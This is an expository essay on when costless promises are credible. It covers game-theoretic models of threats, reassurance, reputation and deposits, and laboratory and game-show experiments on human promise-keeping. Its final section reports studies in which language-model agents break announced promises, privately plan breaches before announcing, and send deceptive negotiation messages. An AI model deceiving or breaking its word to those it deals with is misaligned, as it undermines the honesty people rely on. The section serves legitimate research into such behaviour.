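| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High costs made threats significantly more credible than threats that cost nothing, for every mechanism except instalments. Low costs made threats more credible only when the costs were reducible. Quek suggests that participants found it natural for a country to follow through to get its money back.

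The ratings for free signals cast some doubt on that conclusion. A cost of 0 means the same thing in all four versions, yet average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording alone must have had a large effect. In both the tied-hands and the reducible version, a country that backed down would be worse off by the stated amount than one that followed through. Participants rated these two versions about equally at a cost of 2, and again at a cost of 10. Low reducible costs seem to help mainly because participants rated the free version of that signal so low.

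The participants also had nothing at stake, unlike a rival who must decide how to respond. In earlier experiments, Quek had people play signalling games for real incentives. Senders with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, but receivers were equally likely to give way whether or not the sender had.

### Why goodwill is harder to signal than resolve

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that a promise not to fight is usually harder to make credible than a threat to fight. In coercive bargaining, a state wants its rival to believe that it cares enough about a disputed asset to fight for it, while in reassurance it wants its rival to believe that their goals are compatible. Yoder draws on the political scientist Andrew Kydd, who describes bargaining as a way to resolve a conflict of interest and reassurance as a way to avoid one.

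A state has reason to reassure a rival only if the rival is unsure of the state's goals and can protect itself in ways that hurt the state, such as by arming. Models of reassurance usually assume that each state has either stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma preferences, and that its rival cannot tell which.

A state that would fight anyway loses nothing by committing itself to a penalty for backing down. A peaceful state has fewer signals of this kind. The most prominent ways to show goodwill, such as giving up weapons, also make a state easier to attack, so many peaceful states will hesitate. According to Yoder, this hesitation helps hostile states pass for peaceful ones, since they only have to match what a cautious peaceful state would do.

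Fishing companies face the same difficulty. If one ties up its boats for a week to show goodwill while its doubtful rival keeps fishing, it earns 0 a night instead of 1, just as an exploiter making the same gesture would. If it instead made an unconditional promise backed by a penalty, and then learned that its rival was fishing, it would still have to choose between earning 0 and risking the penalty. It could promise to stay off only as long as its rival did, but then the patrol would have to watch both companies.

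A weak state may cooperate because it has no choice, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of what it will do once it is strong. Growing power has the opposite effect in bargaining, because a rising state will be more willing to fight later. For promises, it can raise the penalty needed to deter cheating. If a company's fleet grows until it can earn 9 by exploiting its rival, breaking its promise gains it 6 instead of 2. With a 1 in 4 chance of detection, the penalty formula then requires a penalty of 24, so the 8 that was enough when the company made the promise will no longer deter it.

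The rival may also misread the motive for a friendly act. A company that stops sending boats out at night may want to protect the fish, or it may only want to protect its crew. In the second case, its restraint gives the rival little reason to expect it to stay off the spawning ground by day. Exploiters have good reason to encourage the first interpretation. In bargaining, by contrast, states usually want others to know which issues matter most to them, because they hope for concessions on those issues.

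Yoder gives a theoretical explanation of why a method that makes threats credible may not work as well for promises of restraint. The argument does not imply that reassurance is impossible.

### Reputation as a penalty

Companies that meet every night can penalize each other without a patrol's fines, by refusing to trust a company that has broken its word. Trust is worth 2 a night to a company that keeps its promises. If its discount factor is δ, losing that trust from tomorrow onwards costs it 2δ/(1 − δ). For a company with a discount factor of 0.8, this comes to 8, exactly the penalty needed when it has a 1 in 4 chance of being found out. In general, reputation is enough to keep the company honest if

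δ ≥ 1/(1 + *q*).

If its rival always discovers a betrayal, the discount factor must be at least 1/2, the same threshold as for the opening gift. If the rival discovers only one betrayal in ten, the discount factor must be at least 0.91.

False suspicion weakens reputation in two ways. Suppose there is a 5% chance each night that the rival wrongly concludes an honest company has cheated and stops trusting it for good. The necessary penalty rises from 8 to 10, as before. Trust that may end by mistake is also worth less, so the company with a discount factor of 0.8 now has only about 6.7 to lose. It will cheat, and only companies with discount factors of at least 0.87 will stay honest.

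Gossip has the opposite effect. Lachmann and colleagues note that language lets people share information about who is reliable. If a company deals separately with three rivals who talk to one another, it could lose the trust of all three by betraying one. With a discount factor of 0.8 and no false suspicion, it would then risk losing 24 instead of 8, and a 1 in 12 chance of discovery would deter it from betraying any of them. Reputation does little, however, to restrain a company that is about to leave the lake or has one unusually profitable opportunity to cheat. Lachmann and colleagues expect people to use costly signals in such cases, when they meet only once, when nobody can check what they say, or when they would gain more from a lie than they would lose from any punishment.

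The threat to withdraw trust must be credible. A rival that stops cooperating also falls from 3 to 1 a night, so both companies would gain from cooperating again. A cheat with a discount factor of 0.8 that expects its rival to forgive it after one night expects to lose only 1.6 if discovered, which is too little to deter it even if discovery is certain. Lachmann and colleagues acknowledge that a full account of honest language would have to explain why people carry out the necessary punishments.

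### Deposits and compensation

A deposit avoids part of this problem because the company hands over the money before it can cheat. Nobody has to pursue it for payment afterwards, although someone must still decide whether it cheated. The deposit works like the reducible cost in Quek's experiment, in which the country gets its money back if it does what it said it would.

Honest companies get their deposits back but lose the use of the money in the meantime. A deposit of 8 costs them 0.4 a year if they could otherwise earn 5% on it. Poor companies may be unable to pay a deposit. A company that has only 6 to lose cannot forfeit 8, so the patrol would have to catch at least one cheat in three to keep it honest. Once a penalty exceeds what the company owns, raising it further cannot make up for less detection.

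Who receives the forfeited money also matters. Suppose the penalty is 8, the patrol catches one cheat in four, and the money goes to the victim. A company that cooperates and is cheated then receives 2 on average, whereas it would have earned only 1 if it had fished the spawning ground too, so it does better by cooperating even if it is sure that its rival will cheat. Compensation can therefore reduce the need for trust as well as make promises more reliable, and it gives the victim a reason to insist on payment.

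It also gives companies a reason to accuse honest rivals. If some of these accusations succeed, honest companies are more likely to be penalized, and deterring cheating then requires a larger penalty. Whoever judges a claim should therefore not profit from it.

In 2013, The Anh Han and colleagues modelled agreements of this kind in an evolving population. Players could pay to arrange an agreement before a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and anyone who accepted it and then defected owed compensation. Cooperation became common as long as arranging the agreement was not too expensive. It was more common than when players punished defectors without a prior agreement, especially if both sides shared the cost of arranging it.

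The fishing payoffs show why it helps to share the cost of arranging an agreement. Suppose that cost is 0.5 and both companies keep the agreement. If the company that proposes it pays the whole cost, it earns 2.5 and its rival earns 3, so each would rather wait for the other to propose. If both wait, there is no agreement and each earns 1. If they split the cost, each earns 2.75 whichever of them proposes, so neither gains by waiting.

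## Whether people keep costless promises: the experiments

A typical laboratory experiment removes almost every penalty for breaking a promise. Strangers play for small sums, never learn each other's names and cannot take revenge. If people cared only about the money, nobody would keep or believe a promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Many people do keep such promises, but how many depends heavily on the game and on what the experimenter lets them say.

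### How much talk helps

*Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) combined 35 years of published experiments on prisoner's dilemmas and similar games. According to *Not Just Babble* (Bochet and Putterman, 2004), the data covered 130 treatments from 37 studies, and face-to-face talk raised cooperation more than any other feature Sally examined, including the size of the gain from cooperating. Elinor Ostrom later summarized his estimate as a rise in cooperation of more than 45 percentage points in one-shot games.

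Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, pooled 45 effect sizes and found that talk raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations on average. This means that about three times in four, a random person who could talk would be more cooperative than a random person who could not. Face-to-face discussion raised cooperation by 1.21 standard deviations, but written messages raised it by only 0.46.

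These averages do not isolate the effect of promises. People who talk also get to know each other a little and can judge whether the other person seems cooperative. He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015) tried to separate these influences in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, an experiment in which face-to-face talk raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. They attribute about 74% of that rise, or roughly 41 points, to people recognizing cooperative partners and adjusting their own choices. If they are right, listeners learn more from meeting the speaker than from the promise.

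Talk can increase cooperation even when it has nothing to do with the game. In *Encouraging cooperation*, participants discussed something else before they faced a prisoner's dilemma, so they had no occasion to make promises about it. Putting people in the same group had a weak effect on its own, but participants cooperated more after a discussion in which they had to coordinate on a task with real consequences.

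### Aumann's stag hunt in the laboratory

Aumann argued that a promise to hunt stag is uninformative if the speaker would want the listener to believe it whichever move the speaker planned to make. Charness tested this on students in Barcelona, using three versions of Aumann's game. Each player got 90 if both hunted stag and 70 if both hunted rabbits. If only one hunted stag, the rabbit hunter got 80 and the stag hunter got 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version. Students played ten rounds, each with a random partner. In every pair, one student announced a move by ticking a box on a paper form, and was then free to choose either move.

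Charness also ran sessions without messages, sessions in which the sender chose a move before writing the message, and sessions with a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone knew the order of the choices.

| Condition | Senders who promised to cooperate | Promises kept | All players who cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no message | – | – | 35% |
| Stag hunt, message first | 95% | 94% | 91% |
| Stag hunt, move first | 82% | 57% | 47% |
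| Prisoner's dilemma, message first | 79% | 10% | 10% |

When senders spoke before choosing, talk nearly solved the problem. It worked about equally well in all three versions of the game, although a player deciding whether to hunt stag needed to be only two-thirds sure that the other would do the same in the safest version and seven-eighths sure in the riskiest.

When the message came first, 99% of senders who hunted stag had announced it, but so had 19 of the 30 who hunted rabbits, so the likelihood ratio was only about 1.6. When the move came first, it was about 1.5. "Stag" was therefore about equally weak evidence of the sender's move in both conditions, but far more senders hunted stag when they spoke first. This fits Farrell's reply to Aumann, that a speaker who has not yet decided may be influenced by her own announcement.

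The results from the move-first condition are less conclusive. It had only six groups of six students, and the groups behaved very differently from one another. Two hunted stag almost every time, two soon settled on rabbits, and two were still divided after ten rounds. Charness could not distinguish the results statistically from those without messages. About a third of the senders who had chosen rabbits admitted it, although a successful lie would have earned them 80 instead of 70.

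Clark, Kay and Sefton, in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (2001), found a weaker effect. Both players in their experiment sent messages at the same time, by computer. In a game with Aumann's structure, players announced the stag move in 81% of messages but chose it only 42% of the time, compared with 19% without messages. When both had announced it, they chose it half the time.

They also repeated an earlier game in which the safe move pays the same whatever the other player does, as hunting hare does in Skyrms's version. Players who had both announced the stag move chose it 96% of the time. Besides the motive to lie, the games differ in how sure a player needs to be that the other will choose stag, which is 87.5% in the first game and 80% in this one. But that gap seems too small to explain a fall from 96% to 50%. Aumann was apparently right that people doubt a promise when the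 speaker has an interest in being believed, but wrong that the promise then has no effect.

Charness suggests three possible reasons why the Barcelona students trusted each other so much more. A message from one side may be easier to interpret than two simultaneous ones, a message written on paper may carry more weight than one sent by computer, and the students may have expected more cooperation from one another. His prisoner's dilemma experiment rules out another explanation, that students felt bound by anything they had put in writing, because students in it broke about nine promises in ten.

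### Words against deeds

A listener may be able to look at what the speaker did last time instead of relying on a promise. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2000) compared the two kinds of evidence. Students in Pittsburgh played ten rounds of each of three games, against a different opponent every round. In some sessions, one player in each pair sent a message announcing a move. In others, one player saw what the opponent had done in the previous round against someone else. In the rest, the players had no information about each other.

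The games were a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt like Skyrms's, and chicken, in which each player does best by defecting if the other cooperates and by cooperating if the other defects. In the prisoner's dilemma, players cooperated 22% of the time without information and 40% of the time with either messages or observation. In the stag hunt, they cooperated 61% of the time without information, 84% with messages and 76% with observation.

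The table gives the share of players who cooperated after promising to, and the share who cooperated after an opponent had seen them cooperate in the previous round. The likelihood ratios, calculated from Duffy and Feltovich's counts, compare how often cooperators and defectors gave each signal.

| Game | Cooperated after a promise | Cooperated after being seen to cooperate | Likelihood ratio, promise | Likelihood ratio, past act |
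|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 51% | 63% | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Stag hunt | 92% | 87% | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Chicken | 62% | 78% | 1.1 | 1.6 |

In the stag hunt, where the speaker has no reason to lie, a promise predicted the speaker's behavior slightly better than a past act did. It was a worse predictor than a past act in the other two games, and in chicken it gave the listener almost no information. An announcement that the speaker would *not* cooperate was especially useful in the stag hunt, because only 5% of those who went on to cooperate had made one.

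About half of the promises in this prisoner's dilemma were true, compared with a tenth in Barcelona. Speakers also had less to gain by breaking them. Breaking a promise to a cooperator raised the speaker's payoff from 70 to 80, compared with 90 to 120 in Barcelona. This is what we would expect if many people dislike lying but will do it when the gain is large enough. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

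In Pittsburgh, players who heard a promise to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma could expect about 41 points from cooperating and 61 from defecting, but half of them cooperated. Those who cooperated seem to have wanted to reward a cooperative partner, even if it meant earning fewer points.

A past defection in a prisoner's dilemma is hard to interpret because it may have been motivated by greed, fear or revenge. Bracht and Feltovich (2009), in *Whatever you say, your reputation precedes you*, avoided this problem with a trust game. An investor either keeps 2 or passes it to an allocator, who receives 8. The allocator either keeps all 8 or splits it equally with the investor. Investing pays on average only if allocators split at least half the time. After five practice rounds, participants played ten more under one of four conditions.

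| Condition | Investors who invested | Allocators who then split |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 40% | 41% |
| Message from the allocator | 41% | 40% |
| Investor sees the allocator's last choice | 63% | 82% |
| Both | 71% | 88% |

Messages had no significant effect on either player. Showing investors one of their allocator's past choices doubled the share of allocators who split, even though each investor would meet a new allocator next time. Allocators knew that the next investor would see what they did. In the final round, when there was no next investor, splitting fell to roughly the level without observation. So observation helped investors tell honest allocators from dishonest ones, and it also gave dishonest allocators a reason to split.

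### Disappointing others or breaking one's word

Two explanations of promise-keeping have received the most attention. One is that people feel guilty about disappointing others, and a promise raises the other person's expectations. The other is that people dislike breaking their word, whatever the other person expects.

Charness and Dufwenberg proposed the first in *Promises and Partnership* (2006). Their game has two players, here called Anna and Ben. If Anna opts out, each gets $5. If she opts in, Ben can either take $14 and leave her nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gives her $12 unless it comes up one, for an average of $10. If Anna gets nothing, she cannot tell whether Ben took the $14 or rolled a one. Of the people in Ben's position, 44% chose to roll when they could not send Anna a message, and 67% did when they could write whatever they liked.

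Guilt could produce this rise as follows. Suppose Ben believes that Anna puts probability τ on his rolling, so that she expects 10τ dollars. If he takes the $14, she gets nothing, and he feels a loss of *g* for every dollar by which he has disappointed her. Taking the money is then worth 14 − 10*g*τ to him, and he rolls if

10*g*τ ≥ 4.

With *g* at 1/2, Ben rolls only if τ is at least 0.8. If a promise raises Anna's expectations from 0.5 to 0.9 and Ben knows this, his best move changes from cheating to rolling. Charness and Dufwenberg asked people in Ben's position what they thought Anna expected, and those who thought she expected more were more likely to roll.

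That correlation may also arise because people who intend to roll assume that others expect it. And if Ben loses *k* by breaking his word, he will roll after a promise whenever *k* is at least 4, whatever Anna expects. Promising raises Anna's expectations and also commits Ben to rolling, so an ordinary experiment cannot separate the two effects.

Vanberg found a way to do so in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008). Pairs of people exchanged messages, often promising each other to roll, before they knew which of them would decide. The experimenter then chose one decider from each pair and gave half of the deciders a new partner. These deciders knew of the switch and could read what the new partner's original partner had promised. The new partners didn't know of the switch, so their expectations stayed the same.

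A decider may be paired with a new partner who has received a promise from someone else. If deciders only dislike disappointing people, they should treat this partner as if they had made the promise themselves. If they dislike breaking their word, they should feel freer to take the money, since they promised this person nothing.

Among deciders who had made a promise, nearly three quarters rolled when they kept their original partner, and little more than half rolled after a switch. Deciders with a new partner rolled about equally often whether or not somebody else had made that partner a promise, although they recognized that partners who had received one expected more. A dislike of disappointing others cannot by itself explain either result.

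The listener's expectations do seem to matter once someone has made a promise. In *Promises and Expectations* (2017), Ederer and Stremitzer randomly varied how much the listener could rely on the promise, and people who had promised were more likely to cooperate when the listener could rely on it more. Perhaps people feel much more responsible for expectations they raised themselves than for those someone else raised.

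### When messages do not help

Numerical announcements do not work, although any clear announcement should if a preference for keeping one's word were enough. Bochet and Putterman gave each member of a four-person group 10 experimental dollars a round for ten rounds. Members could keep the money or put any or all of it into a common fund, which paid each of the four 40 cents for every dollar in it. If all contributed everything, each ended the round with 16 dollars, but each would always earn more by contributing less.

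In some sessions, members could announce possible contributions and revise them for up to 90 seconds before deciding. The announcements did not change average contributions. In an earlier experiment by Bochet, Page and Putterman, groups that could write freely in a chat room did almost as well as groups that met face to face.

The average was the same with announcements, but groups varied more. The best groups with announcements did better than the best groups without them, and the worst did worse. In groups whose members contributed less than they had announced in the first four rounds, later contributions were lower by about 95 cents for each dollar of the average gap. Bochet and Putterman think that early lies destroyed trust, though less cooperative people may also have lied more at the start and given less at the end.

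Bochet and Putterman next let group members choose the statement "I promise to contribute", followed by an amount, or decline to promise. The instructions made clear that members could then contribute a different amount, which drew chuckles or raised eyebrows in every session. Promises significantly raised average contributions only in sessions where members could also pay 25 cents to take a dollar from someone else. Contributions and earnings in those sessions were higher than in any other condition, including punishment without promises. Bochet and Putterman estimate that a member who broke a promise lost about 4 dollars to punishment. Members could use the promises as a standard for deciding whom to punish, and the possibility of punishment made people take promises more seriously.

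A penalty for broken promises can also fail if people are free not to promise. *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas* (Camera, Casari and Bigoni, 2011) reports an experiment at Purdue University in which groups of four played a prisoner's dilemma in changing pairs. After each round there was a 95% chance of another, so cooperation could be an equilibrium. Players saw how many people in their group had cooperated, but not who. In one condition, each player announced "cooperate", "defect" or "not sure" before every round. In another, the announcement held for four rounds. Any player could then pay 1 point for an audit, which took 10 points from everyone who had announced "cooperate" or "defect" and done otherwise, but nothing from those who had announced "not sure".

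| | Announcements only | Announcements with audits |
|---|---|---|
| **Announced cooperation** | 61% | 32% |
| **Cooperated after announcing it** | 64% | 89% |
| **Likelihood ratio of the announcement** | 1.5 | 7 |
| **Cooperated in the first round** | 78% | 65% |

The audits made a promise far more informative, but cooperation did not rise. Players who promised to cooperate were easy to exploit, so most players chose "not sure". Defectors who had promised nothing requested almost half of the audits. For one point, such a player could make sure that those who had promised to cooperate kept their word while he exploited them. Breaking a promise gained a player 5 points in that round. Somebody requested an audit in 45% of rounds, so the expected penalty was about 4.5 points, slightly too little to deter a player who thought only of that round.

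It is safer to conclude that structured messages did not raise cooperation at Purdue than that they lowered it. In a regression on individual choices, cooperation was about 9 percentage points lower with announcements alone than with no communication, and 26 points lower with audits. But when Camera and colleagues compared average cooperation between groups, neither condition differed significantly from no communication. Each condition also had only two sessions.

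A free chat, by contrast, led every player to cooperate in the first round and nearly all of them to cooperate afterwards, even though nobody could audit anything. All the groups discussed a plan for cooperating, but only 40% discussed punishing anyone who departed from it, so threats were apparently not essential. This result comes from a single session, but it agrees with the chat room results from the earlier public goods experiment.

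### Promises worth thousands

Players in the Pittsburgh prisoner's dilemma gained an average of 10 cents by breaking a promise to a cooperator. Game shows provide evidence about larger temptations. In the final round of the British programme *Golden Balls*, two contestants talk face to face and then each secretly chooses to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that person gets it all, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Stealing never pays less than splitting, and it pays twice as much if the other contestant splits.

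Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler found in *Split or Steal?* (2012) that a little over half of the contestants split, for stakes averaging more than $20,000. The rest stole, even though friends, colleagues and a television audience would see the choice and might hold it against them.

Almost everyone wants to appear cooperative in such a conversation, so a listener has to distinguish between cooperative statements. In *Malleable Lies*, Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder (2019) sorted contestants' statements into four kinds, by whether they were explicit about what the speaker would do and whether they were conditional. Examples of each kind follow.

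| | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** | "I will split." | "I will split if you do." |
| **Implicit** | "I want us both to go home happy." | "If you're fair with me, you have nothing to worry about." |

Contestants whose statements were conditional or only implied an intention to split were less likely to split. Turmunkh and colleagues explain this by a dislike of lying. A contestant who intends to steal but would rather not lie will choose words that leave room for an excuse. Saying "I will split" and then stealing is a lie, but a contestant who said "I will split if you do" can claim to have doubted the other contestant, and one who said they wanted both of them to go home happy may even have meant it.

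The effect of a promise's wording is hard to explain by guilt about expectations alone. Vague reassurance can raise a listener's hopes as much as a plain promise, and disappointing those hopes should feel equally bad. The wording matters more if people care whether what they said was literally true.

Contestants chose their own words, and their promises may be informative largely for that reason. Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven studied another television prisoner's dilemma in *Promises and Cooperation* (2010). Contestants who volunteered a promise were much more likely to share the money than those who did not, but promises that the host had asked for did not predict sharing. Refusing the host's request looks bad, so contestants who plan to take the money also promise to share it. If all contestants had to say "I will split", the sentence might likewise become much less informative.

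### From people to firms

These experiments suggest that a promise is better evidence of cooperation if the speaker volunteered it, stated it plainly and without conditions, and made it before deciding what to do. It is also better evidence if the speaker gains little by breaking it and the listener will find out if it is broken. It also helps if the speaker is the person who will act and, ideally, has met the listener.

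A firm's public promise usually lacks some of these features. Lawyers may have drafted it, and the firm may have made it because a government or a journalist asked. Most people will read it rather than hear it from someone they can question, and in Balliet's analysis written messages had less than half the effect of conversation. If people mostly learn from talk by recognizing cooperative individuals, as He and colleagues suggest, a rival who meets a sincere chief executive may learn about the executive but little about the firm.

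The dislike of breaking one's word is also personal. The executive who makes a promise may leave, or investors may overrule her. Vanberg's deciders did little to honour a stranger's promise, even though they had read it and knew someone was counting on it. A new chief executive might feel the same about a predecessor's pledge. People may also behave worse when they decide as a group. In a 2003 review of experiments, Wildschut and colleagues found that groups competed more than individuals in games of this kind.

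But firms have reputations, which laboratory experiments are designed to exclude. A firm that expects to deal with the same rivals for years is like the allocators whose next investor would see what they had done. It may keep its promises to protect its reputation, even if nobody inside it feels any obligation.

In Vanberg's experiment, the deciders had no connection with the person who had made the promise to their new partner. A firm's new executive, by contrast, belongs to the organization that made the pledge and may feel bound by it. An experiment could test this by having teams of three play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against each other. Each team would have a spokesperson, who could make a promise after talking freely with the other side. The experimenter would then randomly assign the team's move to the spokesperson, the whole team by majority vote, or a newcomer who joins the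 team, shares its earnings and has read the conversation. The other team would not learn who chose.

If newcomers kept their team's promises as often as spokespersons did, the obligation would belong to the team. If newcomers cooperated no more often on teams that had promised than on teams that had not, it would belong only to the person who spoke. The experimenter would need about 90 teams that had made promises in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in promise-keeping from 75% to 55%. Some teams could also play knowing that future opponents would see whether they had kept their word, to test how far reputation makes up for the absence of a personal promise.

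## Whether AI agents keep costless promises

Large language models increasingly act as agents, reading a description of a situation and choosing what to do on someone's behalf. They learned from human writing, so they may have picked up people's reluctance to break their word, or only the way people talk about it. Researchers have tested this with games similar to those used in laboratory experiments with people.

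### Promises the models did not choose

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models on six games, each played once in groups of three, four or five. Each model read the rules, which included an instruction to maximize its payout, along with the action it had "publicly announced" and the other players' announcements. It then chose its real action in private and briefly explained it. The researchers went through every combination of announcements that affected the payoffs, asked each model five times, and counted its most common answer.

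On average, the models departed from their announced action in 56.6% of scenarios, and group size made almost no difference. A model that ignored its own announcement would have departed from it in 66.7% of scenarios. The researchers paired each announcement equally often with every set of announcements by the others, so such a model would depart half the time in the three games with two actions and five times in six in the three games with six. The nine models' announcements therefore had some influence on their actions, but not much. The averages by game below come from Shi and colleagues' figures for each model.

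| Game | What each player decides | Departed from announcement | Rate if ignoring own announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's dilemma | Whether to bear a cost that saves everyone from a larger loss | 37% | 50% |
| Diner's dilemma | Whether to order a cheap or an expensive dish when the group splits the bill | 51% | 50% |
| El Farol bar | Whether to go to a bar that is fun only if fewer than half go | 67% | 50% |
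| Public goods | How many of 5 tokens to put into a shared pool | 55% | 83% |
| Weakest link | How much effort to make, from 0 to 5, when the lowest effort sets the reward | 61% | 83% |
| Tragedy of the commons | How many fish to catch, from 0 to 5, in a lake that may collapse | 68% | 83% |

Only Qwen3-30B kept most of its promises, with a deviation rate of 29.4%. The other eight models had rates from 54.0% to 68.2%. GPT-5-mini's was 66.7%, the rate we would expect if it ignored its announcements. In the public goods game, Qwen3-30B always contributed what it had announced. When GPT-5 announced a contribution above zero, it almost always gave less than it had announced.

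In the El Farol game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite of what it had announced in every scenario with three or four players. A listener who knew this could have predicted its action perfectly from its announcement, so the announcements were as informative as if they had all been true. A high rate of broken promises therefore does not by itself make promises uninformative.

### Who gains when a model breaks its word

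Shi and colleagues sorted the deviations into four kinds by how they would affect the model and the group if everyone else did what they had announced. They then calculated how often the models made each kind when it was available.

| Kind of deviation | Model's own payoff | Group's welfare | Made when available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | No worse | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Rises | Worse | 38.4% |
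| Altruistic | Does not rise | Better | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Does not rise | No better | 19.3% |

In one scenario, the model is one of three fishermen sharing a lake that collapses if they catch more than 9 fish in total. The model has announced a catch of 2, and the others have announced 4 each. If everyone keeps their word, they catch 10 fish, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. The model can save the lake by breaking its promise in either of two ways, and few people would call either a betrayal. Catching 1 fish is a win-win deviation, because the model still gets a fish. Catching none is an altruistic deviation, because only the others benefit.

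The diner's dilemma, a prisoner's dilemma with several players, gives clearer evidence of exploitation. GPT-5 and its two smaller versions broke every promise to order the cheap dish and kept every promise to order the expensive one. Llama-3.3-70B kept most of its promises to order the cheap dish and broke every promise to order the expensive one. Breaking those promises lowered its own payoff and saved the others money. All of these models broke between half and two thirds of their promises in this game, so a single deviation rate would not show the difference between them.

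Another model, GPT-5.1, graded the explanations for 20,428 deviations by how far each acknowledged a broken promise. About half never mentioned the announcement. Only 16% used terms such as lying or defecting to describe the choice, or reasoned strategically about the announcement, for example by noting that nothing enforced it. The rest mentioned the announcement only as a fact or described a change of plan in neutral words. GPT-5-mini's explanations left out the announcement in 83% of cases, whereas 40% of Qwen3-235B's used terms such as lying or defecting or reasoned strategically about the announcement.

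Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models were maximizing their payoffs without reflection, not deliberately deceiving anyone. The models' explanations are weak evidence for this, because they had to be brief and may have left out considerations that affected the choice. In one published example, the explanation supports keeping a promise to catch no fish, but the recorded catch is 5.

The study's main limitation is that the researchers assigned the announcements, so the models broke promises they had not chosen to make. Shi and colleagues argue that models that break assigned promises would probably also break their own. That inference would be risky with people, who feel less bound by promises that somebody else made or asked them to make. A model may also treat an assigned announcement as just a fact about the scenario.

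### Promises the models wrote themselves

In a follow-up, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let models write their own announcements. GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 played the same six games in groups of five for ten rounds. In each round, every model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose its action.

In groups made up of a single model, agents broke between 0% and 98.6% of the promises they had written themselves, depending on the model and the game. Claude never broke a promise in the weakest-link game but broke 61.9% of them in the volunteer's dilemma. GPT-5.2 broke 15.3% in the weakest-link game and 96.7% in the diner's dilemma. Where models broke their promises most often, they had privately planned more than 90% of the breaches before making the promise. The instructions may have encouraged this, since models had to state separately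 what they planned to do and what they would announce.

In the diner's dilemma, keeping promises did not always go with cooperating. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, they usually began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round, they were announcing the expensive dish and ordering it. Their announcements were now honest, but they still earned 2 each instead of the 3 they would have earned if everyone had ordered the cheap dish. In all-Llama groups, the models announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one, and earned almost 3 each.

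A single Llama agent earned 0.82 a round among four GPT-5.2 agents, which earned 2.37 each, and 0.02 among four Claude agents, which earned 2.62 each. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treated the others' announcements as commitments, while the other models treated them as cheap talk. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else, which fits this explanation. But in all-Llama groups, it ordered the cheap dish even though the others had announced the expensive one, so it wasn't simply matching what it heard.

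Models seem to keep their word about as well as people do in a richer game. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game of conquest in which four players negotiate privately and nothing enforces their deals. A mixed set of six models kept 70.2% of their agreements, compared with 65.4% for people playing from the same starting positions, a difference that could be due to chance. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept 77.7%, significantly more than people did. But a player that usually keeps its deals may still mislead others about its aims. Judging by its private reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro sent deceptive messages in 31.2% of its negotiations, compared with 20.2% for the mixed set.

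None of these studies isolates the effect of writing one's own promise, because the follow-up also changed the models and the number of rounds. A cleaner test would let one agent write a promise and assign the identical promise to another copy of the same model in the same game. If the first agent kept its promise more often, the difference would be due to having written it. Adding a third copy that made no promise would show whether promising changes what a model does or whether the model would have done the same anyway.

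### How much depends on the game

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, obtained a much more encouraging result in a stag hunt with four different models. Each got 10 points if all four hunted stag. Otherwise, stag hunters got nothing and hare hunters got 3. Without talk, the models never hunted stag. When each could first broadcast a single word, usually "stag", they hunted stag 96.7% of the time.

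Hunting stag was worth the risk only if a player saw at least a 30% chance that all three others would do the same, or about a 67% chance for each if they decided independently. As in Skyrms's stag hunt, no player could gain by luring the others into hunting stag. The models also had instructions to send a message that would help them coordinate, which may have contributed to the result.

Talk was less useful when interests conflicted. Madmoun and Lahlou also had models play a public goods game in which players could pay to punish one another. Players got back only 0.4 tokens for each token they contributed. Talk raised contributions from 48% to 71% of what the players had, but average payoffs fell from 184 to 128 because other models exploited and punished those that signalled cooperation. In another version, players got back the full value of each token, so contributing cost them nothing.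 Models that could talk contributed everything in that version.

The type of game therefore explains much of the contrast with Shi and colleagues' 56.6%, but how they constructed their scenarios also matters. Their weakest-link game resembles a stag hunt, because each player does best by matching the lowest effort among the others. When announcements were assigned, the one given to the model matched that effort in only one scenario in six. A model that always made the best choice would therefore have broken its word in 83% of these scenarios, without exploiting anyone. When the models wrote their own announcements, two of the three seldom or never broke them in this game.

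Models also differ in ways the game doesn't explain. *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of message on four models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Messages changed the agents' payoffs in most cases, but without a predictable pattern. They tended to reduce cooperation when the researchers had told at least one agent in a pair to be selfish, though the size and direction of the effect depended on the model.

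### Steadier play is not promise-keeping

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had four small open-weight models play four games over ten rounds. Without messages, the models changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time. When both players sent a one-sentence message before each round, the rate fell to 18.9%.

How often a model switches actions does not show whether it kept its promises. A model that defects in every round never switches, even if it promised to cooperate each time. Lorè and colleagues did find that talk increased cooperation and payoffs, so the steadier behaviour was not just steady defection.

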